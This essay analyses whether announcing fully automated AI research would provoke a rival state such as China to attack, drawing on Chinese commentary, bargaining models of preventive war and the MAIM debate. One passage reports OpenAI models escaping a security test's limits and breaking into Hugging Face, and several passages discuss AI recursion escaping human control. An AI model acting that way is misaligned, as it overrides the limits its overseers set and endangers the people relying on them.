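On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers read the journal's term more loosely, as "intelligence burst". The article does not call for slowing down, and some may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

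Six months earlier, the same journal published an article by Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research academy, under a title that translates as *Accurately grasping the frontier of AI development and the competitive landscape*. Yu treated AI as a driver of industrial transformation and its faster development as a strategic question for China. Much official writing still has this emphasis. On 1 December the *People's Daily* published *Speeding up a safe and controllable system of AI development*, in which Zhang Hongshi (2026) quoted Xi Jinping's demand that AI always remain under human control. Zhang listed loss of control among the risks but did not mention self-improvement. Zhang also asked countries to share information about AI risks, which a Chinese official could at least cite in favour of notification.

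Chinese commentators who worry about loss of control often blame the United States for it. In July, after OpenAI models escaped the limits of a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *Who takes the blame for a possible loss of control over AI?* (2026). Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people see the risk as real, faulted American policy for putting the market before safety, and rejected any halt to development. An official who shared that view and received an American notice might well suspect the United States of carelessness before suspecting it of planning conquest.

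The wording of a notice could also cause trouble. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks American researchers describe, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But Beijing has dismissed recent American warnings as "fearmongering", and in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart.

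Other Chinese writers doubt that AI capabilities could grow explosively. Yang Jianlei's *What we need more of as AI grows stronger* (2026), published in the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscript*, calls AI a tool of production, denies that it is "digital life", and warns that mystifying it could lead to strategic misjudgment. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the scholar Jiang Yuhao's argument that enormous spending on AI has produced few efficiency gains outside the technology sector. A government that listened mainly to these two would probably treat a notice of automated research as industrial news rather than a threat.

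Yang also admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. If China's leaders believed in an intelligence explosion, the shortage would make a notice much more frightening, because they could not count on catching up by automating their own research. In the formula, China's s would be lower than America's, and the lead would keep growing after both sides had automated.

China's laboratories take self-improvement more seriously than Yang or Jiang does. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has called it a critical path to artificial general intelligence that brings new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and jacquesthibs quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In September, researchers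 from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which sets out five stages toward AI that improves without people (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). Chow described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic (*China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026).

But a laboratory can treat self-improvement as an engineering goal without fearing it as a weapon. Thompson cites Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work, including work on alignment and security. For them, a notice would be a useful sign that the method works. Thompson also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come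 slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world. On that view, a laboratory that automates only software research has not yet done the hard part. Similarly, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect human-level AI, but not superintelligence.

A rival that believed in the danger wouldn't necessarily want to attack, either. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the *People's Daily* (2026) that building the first superintelligence might not need international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. Zeng warned against an arms race and preferred to slow down slightly while the safety work was done. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

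A notice might cause more alarm in Washington than in Beijing. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if the United States lost AI to China, because a superintelligent China could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities. If a Chinese laboratory automated its research first, Beijing would be notifying a government in which a senior official already holds this view. American laboratories are ahead for now, so the first notice would more likely go to Beijing, where the leadership seems less convinced.

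## How a notice changes a rival's decision to attack

A rival that feels threatened still has to decide whether an attack is worth the losses it would bring. It could instead accept a deal, such as a share of the benefits or a promise of restraint, and both sides would avoid a fight. So the third premise, that a notice makes attack more likely than silence would, depends on why such a deal might fail and on what the notice adds to the rival's reasons to attack.

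### Why a bargain can fail

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that calculate carefully ever fight. War destroys wealth and lives, so some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes an imaginary country, Strongland, with an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville. Suppose each would also lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Strongland should then prefer any settlement that gives it more than 70 percent to war, and Weakville should prefer any that leaves it more than 10 percent, so both would be better off with any split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 percent.

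Fearon identified two main reasons why states might still fail to reach such a deal. They may have reason to hide or bluff about their strength or resolve, which can lead one side to offer too little. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side will later be strong enough to break the deal and cannot bind itself now to keep it.

If hidden information causes wars, telling a rival more should make war less likely, but if commitment problems cause them, a notice could bring one on by showing the rival that its position is about to get worse. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, criticizes most formal models for assuming that fully informed states would never fight, and gives Britain in the 1930s as a counterexample. British leaders were unsure for years what Hitler wanted. They became readier to fight as they grew more certain, because they learned that satisfying him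 would take more than they were willing to give.

A country with an automated laboratory could promise to share its AI's benefits and leave the rival's government alone. The promise might suit both sides today, but nobody could make the country keep it if its lead became decisive. This could affect the rival's decision to attack even if the rival doesn't expect an invasion. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, quote Fearon's view that a declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

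### When no promise is large enough

Powell worked out how fast power has to shift before every possible bargain fails. In the model, states 1 and 2 divide a pie of size one in each period, forever. A pie in the next period is worth δ times as much as a pie now, so the value today of all the pies is B = 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state could secure by fighting at time t. State 1 is growing stronger, so it corresponds to the country with the automated laboratory, and state 2 is the rival.

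To prevent an attack, state 1 has to offer state 2 at least M₂(t). It can give up the whole of the current pie, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it will never settle for less than M₁(t + 1), because it could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t + 1)]. If that is less than M₂(t), state 2 does better by attacking now. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition:

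δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much power moves to state 1 in one period. The right side is what the two states together would save by not fighting.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that B is 10, and a war would destroy a fifth of B. If the two sides are evenly matched, each can expect 4 from fighting. Now suppose state 1's chance of winning will jump from 50 to 90 percent in the next period, which raises what it can expect from fighting to 7.2. That leaves at most 2.8 for state 2 from then on. The most state 1 can credibly offer now is therefore the whole of the current period's benefit, which is 1, plus 0.9 × 2.8, for a total of 3.52. State 2 attacks because it can expect 4 from fighting now. If state 1's chance of winning rose only to 70 percent, it could offer 4.96, which is enough to prevent the attack.

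The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If state 1's chance of winning rose from 50 to 90 percent over four periods, by 10 percentage points each period, Powell's condition would not hold in any of them. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months is therefore more likely to provoke an attack than a slow recursion that ends with the same lead.

The destruction a war would cause, by contrast, discourages attack. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, a war that destroys a fifth of the prize is worth starting only to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. If it destroys half the prize or more, no shift is large enough. This gives a nuclear-armed rival a strong reason not to start a full-scale war over a laboratory. It is a weaker reason against covert sabotage, which could cause very little destruction, although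 sabotage wouldn't usually settle the dispute as a war does in this model. Bas and Coe point out that limited attacks are less destructive but might have to be repeated.

The two states in Powell's model already know everything relevant, so a notice would give them no new information. A notice can change a rival's decision only if the rival was unsure about something that affects whether an attack is worthwhile.

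### Rivals that watch and wait

In *Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article on preventive war, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision, the threat of attack deters the government from arming, and nobody has to fight. If the rival can't see it, the government may try to finish a weapon in secret. The rival knows this and may attack on thin evidence, even when the government is building nothing. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduced this argument to a general audience.

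Their argument favours openness, but it only partly fits automated research. If a government gave notice before automation began, its rival would have time to object and the government would have time to reconsider. If it gave notice afterwards, a threat could no longer prevent automation, but an attack might still wreck the results. Companies also automate research gradually and for commercial reasons, so there may be no single decision for a threat to deter.

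In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, a technological breakthrough happens by chance. States decide whether to fight based on the shift in power they expect, which may never come. Attacking makes sense only if that shift is likely to come soon and is larger than both sides' combined losses from war. If the chance of a breakthrough rises over time, the threatened state prefers to delay the losses of war and attack only when the breakthrough seems near. By waiting, it risks missing its opportunity to attack.

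Their model also covers two states that both lack the technology, which is the closer parallel if automated research is only a route to decisive weapons. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and whichever gets such weapons alone would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. If each has a 10 percent chance of getting them next year, neither expects to lose ground. Then a notice persuades the rival that the leader's chance is 50 percent. The rival now expects its chance of winning to fall by 16 percentage points on average. But if the rival has secretly automated its own research and also has a 50 percent chance, the expected shift is zero again, and so is its motive for a preventive attack. That rival might react calmly to the notice, and the notifying government would not know why.

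In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that can observe another's weapons programme only imperfectly. It waits until the programme's success seems imminent, and whether it discovers the progress in time depends on chance. The results in the model include surprise breakthroughs, crises over suspected progress and what Bas and Coe call "mistaken" preventive wars. Notices could prevent some of those mistakes if the rival believed them.

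A rival may not believe a notice. In their 2012 article, Bas and Coe consider a state that sends its rival messages about its progress. If the rival can't check the messages, the state will always report slow progress, so the rival ignores them. If inspectors can confirm them, a state with a slow programme gains by revealing it, while a state with a fast one does better to hide it for as long as possible. This supports the case for silence after a laboratory has automated its research, but it also suggests that verified reports that a laboratory has *not* done so could prevent attacks.

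An admission of rapid progress is easier to believe than a denial because it exposes the sender to danger. But a government might still exaggerate to frighten its rival into concessions, or repeat a company's optimistic account of its own products.

### A simple attack condition

A small calculation can bring these considerations together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and predicts nothing about any real government. The rival attacks if

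p × d × e × L > C

where

- p is the rival's belief that the crossing has happened, from 0 to 1;
- d is the chance that the resulting lead becomes decisive;
- e is the chance that an attack would prevent this;
- L is the loss the rival would suffer from a decisive lead;
- C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation.

Suppose L is 100, C is 10, d is 0.5 and e is 0.4. An attack is then worthwhile only if p is above 0.5. The table shows how a notice can change the result.

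| Situation | p | d | e | Expected benefit of attack | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice, and the rival has only suspicions | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | No |
| Prompt notice | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 19 | Yes |
| Late notice, when an attack is less likely to work | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 7.1 | No |
| Prompt notice to a rival that expects to imitate the leader | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.6 | No |
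| No notice, but spies have found strong evidence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 16 | Yes |

The notice changes the decision in the second row because the rival already had every other reason to attack and lacked only the belief that the crossing had happened. The rival in the last row would attack with or without the notice. The notice would also make no difference if retaliation raised the rival's loss from attacking to 25, since the benefit reaches only 19, or if that loss were only 3, since the rival's suspicions alone would then justify an attack. With these numbers, a prompt notice changes the decision only if the loss is between 6 and 19. Outside that range, fear of attack is not a good reason to recommend silence.

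For p to rise from 0.3 to 0.95, the rival must also think the notice about 44 times as likely after a real crossing as without one, by Bayes' rule. If it thought the notice only twice as likely, p would rise to 0.46 and an attack would not quite be worthwhile. A ratio of five would raise p to 0.68, which is enough. So a notice can be dangerous without being very credible, but a rival that suspected a bluff might do nothing.

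The same arithmetic shows how a notice could prevent an attack. Suppose the laboratory has not crossed the threshold, but the rival puts p at 0.3 and would lose 5 by attacking. The expected benefit is 6, which is enough to justify attacking a project that poses no such threat yet. If inspectors confirmed that people still ran the research and p fell to 0.05, the benefit would drop to 1, too little to justify an attack. An agreement that produced many reassuring reports and an occasional alarming one might therefore reduce the total risk of attack, even though the alarming ones were dangerous. Sarah Kreps takes a similar view in *Racing Toward Clarity*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the main danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities, and that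 a faster and more transparent race could be more stable.

### Why timing can matter more than content

The second and third rows of the table describe the same notice, believed equally, and differ only in the date. An attack becomes less likely to work as the laboratory copies its models to other sites, strengthens its defences and passes its discoveries to the armed forces. The rival may be just as frightened as before and still conclude that it is too late to attack.

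Suppose e starts at 0.4 on the day the threshold is crossed and falls by 0.05 a month. If the government gives notice in the third month, the rival's expected benefit from attacking is 11.9, so it attacks. By the fourth month the expected benefit has fallen to 9.5, which is too low for the rival to attack. A government that understood this would want to wait until the fourth month to give notice, but by then the notice would be much less useful to anyone worried about losing control of the systems. A threshold that takes months to confirm, such as OpenAI's indicator of a fivefold speedup, could cause the same delay unintentionally.

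MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who gives fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as an example of a red line. He expects this process to take months. If he is right, a government that reported the crossing immediately would leave its rival time to prepare an attack.

Delay is not always safer, because the leader's advantage may grow while the attack becomes harder. If d rose from 0.5 to 0.9 by the fourth month, the expected benefit would be 17.1 instead of 9.5, and the rival would attack after all. The safe date therefore depends on whether the difficulty of damaging the laboratory grows faster than the threat from its lead, and neither government could measure that with much confidence.

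If the rival receives a forecast before the crossing, by contrast, it can wait, because automation might disappoint and attacking later would bring it the same losses. It could use the time to find the laboratory's weak points and increase e. Whether early notice is safer then depends on what the two governments do before the crossing, particularly whether they negotiate.

### Fact, date, place and intent

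A government can report a crossing without disclosing everything about it. News of the crossing raises p. From the date, a rival can judge how long the lead has been growing and whether an attack could still work. If the government withholds the date, an anxious rival may assume that the crossing has only just happened and that there is still time to act.

Knowing the laboratory's location helps an attacker more directly. If the notice identified the site and raised e from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected benefit of attacking would rise from 19 to 28.5. The belief needed for an attack would also fall from 0.5 to about 0.33, so disclosing the location could endanger a laboratory even if the rival remained doubtful about the crossing. A recipient worried about loss of control needs to know what the systems can do and who can stop them, but often doesn't need to know where the laboratory is. Inspectors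 verifying the claim, however, would probably have to visit.

Intent is the hardest to communicate. If the sender could convince the rival that it would not exploit its lead, and this halved the expected loss to 50, the benefit of attack would fall to 9.5. A promise alone is unlikely to achieve this because of the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, finds that a credible commitment would be difficult if they were very confident both that the United States would have a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it against them. The study describes that case as less realistic than one in which adversaries remain unsure, and expresses hope that restraint could then keep their concern below the level at which they would start a preventive conflict. In the illustration, a modest reduction in L would be enough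 to dissuade a rival near its threshold from attacking.

A notice may also reveal how seriously the sender takes automated research. A sceptical rival that puts d at 0.25 would see a benefit from attack of only 9.5, even if it were 95 percent sure of the crossing. If its officials then reasoned that no government would send an emergency notice about an ordinary improvement in software, they might raise d to 0.5 and attack. The notice would matter even though the rival was already almost sure of the crossing. Naming automated research as a trigger in an agreement could have some of that effect, years before anyone sent a notice.

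Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a similar dilemma for people who advise their own governments. Telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack a rival, but keeping them uninformed seems irresponsible. An official drafting a notice to a foreign government faces the same dilemma and has less control over how readers will interpret the notice.

### How far to trust the calculation

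The condition closely matches the factors that specialists consider. Clark was discussing a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Import AI quotes the study's four main variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their costs, and the perceived inevitability of conflict with the rival. The first corresponds roughly to d and L, the second to e, and the third to C. The fourth affects how large the rival thinks L would be.

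An early version of the study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states are relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent somebody else from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions. A rival that receives a notice of automated research is usually behind, so its motive for attacking would usually be the second, less dangerous one. The paper's conclusions come from analysing three scenarios, since there has been no war over advanced AI from which to estimate a rate.

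The finding also suggests that the notifying state might be the one that attacks, a danger the condition leaves out. Bas and Coe describe the Musket Wars in New Zealand, in which Maori tribes with newly acquired guns tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them. They argue that the motive was preventive, since the other tribes would eventually get guns too. A rival that learned of an American monopoly on automated research might fear that Washington would attack to preserve it, and might strike first. Its motive would be preemptive, and American promises to use the AI peacefully would do little to address it.

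Fearon himself has questioned whether AI would justify such fears. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he sides with those who think nuclear deterrence would survive. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk can win. A rival whose leaders accepted this argument would estimate much lower values for both d and L.

At the other extreme, *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that a potentially infinite payoff would push states into racing and make attack more attractive than moderate, cooperative development. If L were infinite, any suspicion would justify an attack, and a notice would not affect the decision. A government that reasoned this way would already have attacked every frontier laboratory it could reach. Fearon similarly argues that if we imagine AI's powers as unlimited, the only rational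 policy would be to destroy all such work immediately. *The Jackpot Jinx* also objects that nobody has clearly defined a "destabilizing" project. This objection is more useful here, because a rival that can't tell which projects are dangerous has to guess at both p and d.

The condition also compares attacking only with doing nothing. In the second row of the table, attacking brings the rival a net gain of 9. If the rival could instead steal the model at a cost of 2, with a 30 percent chance of removing the threat, its net gain would be about 12. It would then choose theft, even though attacking is better than doing nothing. Bargaining might bring a larger gain still, if the two sides could find terms that the leader would keep.

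Treating the rival as a single decision-maker is another mistake. Powell shows that a faction in power may prefer to fight if war improves its chances of staying in power, even when the country as a whole would gain from a settlement. A public notice that humiliated a government in front of its domestic opponents could therefore be more dangerous than a private one with the same wording.

The calculation's most serious omission is the effect of concealment. In the calculation, silence can only leave the rival less certain, but a rival that discovers a hidden programme may conclude that the leader had a reason to hide it. Suppose that this conclusion doubles the loss the rival expects, from 100 to 200, and that attacking would do the rival 25 units of harm. A rival that had received an honest notice would put the benefit of attacking at 19 and hold back. A rival that learned the same facts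 through its spies would put the benefit at 38 and attack.

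## Mutual assured AI malfunction and whether states would act on it

The best-known forecast that a government would attack a rival's AI project is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues set out in March 2025. They name the full automation of AI research as an activity for rivals to deter. If governments accepted this argument, a state that gave notice of automated research would be admitting to something that invites sabotage.

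### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they think states can already spy on and sabotage a rival's large AI project fairly easily. A government that wants a monopoly on superintelligence therefore has to assume that its competitors will disable the project before it succeeds. This can work without a treaty, as long as governments recognise the position they are in. They also recommend MAIM, and want states to keep their projects vulnerable and make the standoff more stable. Delaney calls the forecast "descriptive" MAIM and the recommendation "normative" MAIM.

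The threatened response escalates from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres (which the authors think are probably unnecessary) and finally broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis of MIRI observes that an attacker who starts low gives the other side a chance to back down and finds out whether a milder attack is enough. If a government announces that it has automated AI research, its rival could skip espionage, because much of the point of espionage is to learn how far a project has got.

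Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect such a project. They argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. If an ordinary data centre takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten, and a rival could interfere throughout. Hackers and disloyal insiders would still be a danger afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that security at most laboratories is lax, the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile, and fixing these weaknesses would badly slow a company down. Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

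The authors accept that such a standoff would be volatile if states did nothing to stabilise it. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and to build data centres far from cities. Governments would also agree on which projects are destabilising, which should protect data centres that only run consumer chatbots from attack. Inspections would help to distinguish these data centres from destabilising projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against hardening a project in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

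The advice on hardening would put a notifying government in a difficult position. Once it had told its rival about automated research, it would have a strong reason to strengthen the laboratory's defences, but the rival could take them as proof that the government meant to race ahead. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it by cyberattack has less reason to use missiles.

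### Recursion as the activity to deter

Most AI work would not provoke a maiming attack under MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge number of AI systems were engineering the next generation on their own. They add that if a recursion escaped human control, it would endanger a country's allies as well as its rivals.

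Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage the attempt is therefore self-defence. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a reader defending MAIM argued that an attempted recursion is a "bid for dominance" in a way that other AI development might not be, since faster research could widen a small lead.

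On this reasoning, reporting full automation comes close to admitting a bid for dominance. Reporting that AI writes most of a laboratory's code does not, because people still direct the research. A government that sent the first notice could reply that it had made no such bid and that a company had simply automated its work bit by bit to save time. Even if true, this would not reassure a rival that feared the systems would escape human control. The same reasoning makes an earlier notice more attractive. A government could report that its laboratories were close to full automation and would wait for talks, which is roughly what the rival's threat is meant to achieve.

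### Whether a rival could see the line

Abecassis judges MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival's capability and will to respond must both be credible. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain, and the state under threat must care enough about costs and benefits to change course.

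A red line at fully automated research does badly on the first few conditions. Abecassis objects that it is the last point at which anyone could react, because very little may separate an AI that develops commercial software on its own from one that builds a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal. Progress towards the line also comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. An earlier line would leave more time to react but would be no easier to monitor. Training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too, whether or not its developers want that. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities and can extend them considerably after training, and a foreign government would have to follow all this from a distance.

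Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws also rely on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja would start with an ambiguous line and sharpen it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, an early, limited attack would show the other side that it had gone too far.

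This is a fair answer if the aim is to make a government hesitate before it starts a recursion, but it is much less helpful to officials deciding whether to send a notice. Suppose their country's laboratory completes 95 percent of its research projects without human correction, while a person still approves each training run. The officials cannot tell whether the rival would treat a report of this as routine or as grounds for sabotage, and a rival that relies on ambiguity has a reason not to tell them. Legalistic wording in the notice wouldn't protect them either.

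Abecassis also finds the original argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a threshold if it can't detect the crossing, and it may be unable to detect it without inspections. Espionage could solve this problem if laboratories are as easy to penetrate as Hendrycks and Khoja believe. Regular notices could also solve it, and would probably be less provocative, but a government asked to provide them would see that it was supplying evidence for an attack on itself. Honest reporting would make MAIM more stable, but the threat of attack gives the leading state a reason not to report honestly.

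### Whether sabotage would stop the project

A deterrent can work by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, or by punishment, which persuades it that success would bring too much harm elsewhere. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and Abecassis doubts that rivals could deny enough. Developers can go back to earlier saved versions of a model. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. In two series of tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in an exercise, but notes that the sample is small.

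The earlier formula for the growth of a lead shows why slowing the leader down could fall short of what an attacker wants. A laboratory that starts six months ahead and moves at five times its rival's pace is 54 months ahead after a year. If sabotage halves the leader's speed, the lead still grows to 24 months. If the leader retaliates and halves the rival's speed as well, the lead grows to 30 months. In both cases the lead is smaller than it would have been without sabotage, but the rival is still falling behind and has to keep attacking.

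RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a related objection in 2025. A government that abandons its project for fear of sabotage loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is worth making even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions to everyone. They also doubt that any state would keep racing against such resistance whatever the consequences. Abecassis partly concedes the point, saying that cautious leaders might give up a project that seemed likely to fail even if the possible prize were enormous.

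A rival that expects to automate its own research within months may only need to delay the leader modestly, which it can do without missiles. A notice therefore seems more likely to provoke covert sabotage or a cyberattack than a strike on a data centre. Abecassis worries that sabotage might not do enough and that the rival would then turn to punishment, threatening targets unrelated to AI, which would make escalation much harder to control.

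### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made this standoff work. They find four of them missing with AI and are unsure about the other three.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI projects, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
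|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual, and no step stands out | Ambiguous lines can deter, and talks can clarify them |
| Defenders can see an attack coming | A state might hide its work, or a rival might misjudge it | States can spy now and develop verification later |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
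| Weapons for retaliation survive a first strike | Unclear | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
| Retaliation would very probably succeed | Sabotage might fail, or the state might rebuild | Sabotage can slow a project without ending it |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | People could lose control of an AI | This is a further reason to deter a recursion |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think this way | Analysts already see the stakes, and norms will change |

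Hendrycks and Khoja say the nuclear comparison is meant to help explain MAIM, and they object to critics who judge MAIM by how well it fits the comparison. They say MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development, because the sabotage comes before the threat is complete. That answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but it removes the main reason to expect a stable standoff. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the accepted response.

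The leading state can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American warning as evidence that vague threats work, but if such a warning protects the American power grid, it should also give some protection to an American data centre. A government that had just received a notice would have to weigh the danger of retaliation before escalating very far.

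Norms also make states reluctant to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments see training an AI as a normal, legitimate activity and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change once officials understand what superintelligence means, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but officials' views would have to change before the notice arrived. An official who received one tomorrow would still have to explain to allies and the public why a private company's research method justified bombing its laboratory.

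### Coercion and premature attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals are defending themselves. That reply is persuasive only if the state's project is a bid for dominance, and the RAND researchers doubt that anyone could be sure it was. They fear that governments would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and attack too early, a situation Mazarr's essay quotes them as calling "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that the first state to reach superintelligence could block the attack altogether.

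Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They also accept the concern of another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, that sudden advances could catch states off guard. They argue that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders and verification would reduce them. They consider escalation between rational states unavoidable without cooperative measures. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work.

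The fear would exist without MAIM, but adopting MAIM as a doctrine would change how officials read a notice. A government with no settled policy on recursion would have to work out what the news meant, and some of its advisers would probably want to wait. If it had publicly promised to disrupt any recursion, it would be under pressure to follow through or admit that it had been bluffing. A rival's adoption of MAIM would therefore be bad news for a state considering notification, even if the policy made that state less likely to start a recursion.

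Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give anyone absolute dominance. He thinks leaders on all sides would see this and remain fairly calm. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development and invest in resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach. But Mazarr allows that a single, profound threshold could change everything if it forced one side to confront strategic defeat. Automated research might not be such a threshold in the laboratory, where it develops over many months. An emergency message from one president to another could make it one, because the message would turn a gradual process into an event that somebody has to respond to.

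### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, having written against MAIM with Wildeford, later weighed the arguments on both sides and estimated how likely it is to slow AI development. The estimate takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and multiplies the chances of three premises:

1. China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered (70 percent).
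2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent. Delaney thinks the strategic logic for attacking is strong, but that Chinese leaders would find the first step hard, psychologically and institutionally. A war over Taiwan would make it easier, since attacks on American AI infrastructure would then seem less outlandish. Delaney bases the third figure on the belief that China could do a good deal of damage without nuclear weapons, and that Americans would much rather avoid a major war. China might also make it easier for Americans to back down by offering to restrain its own AI development.

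These chances are one researcher's judgments, and modest changes to them change the product considerably. It would rise to about 39 percent if each chance were ten percentage points higher and fall to 15 percent if each were ten points lower.

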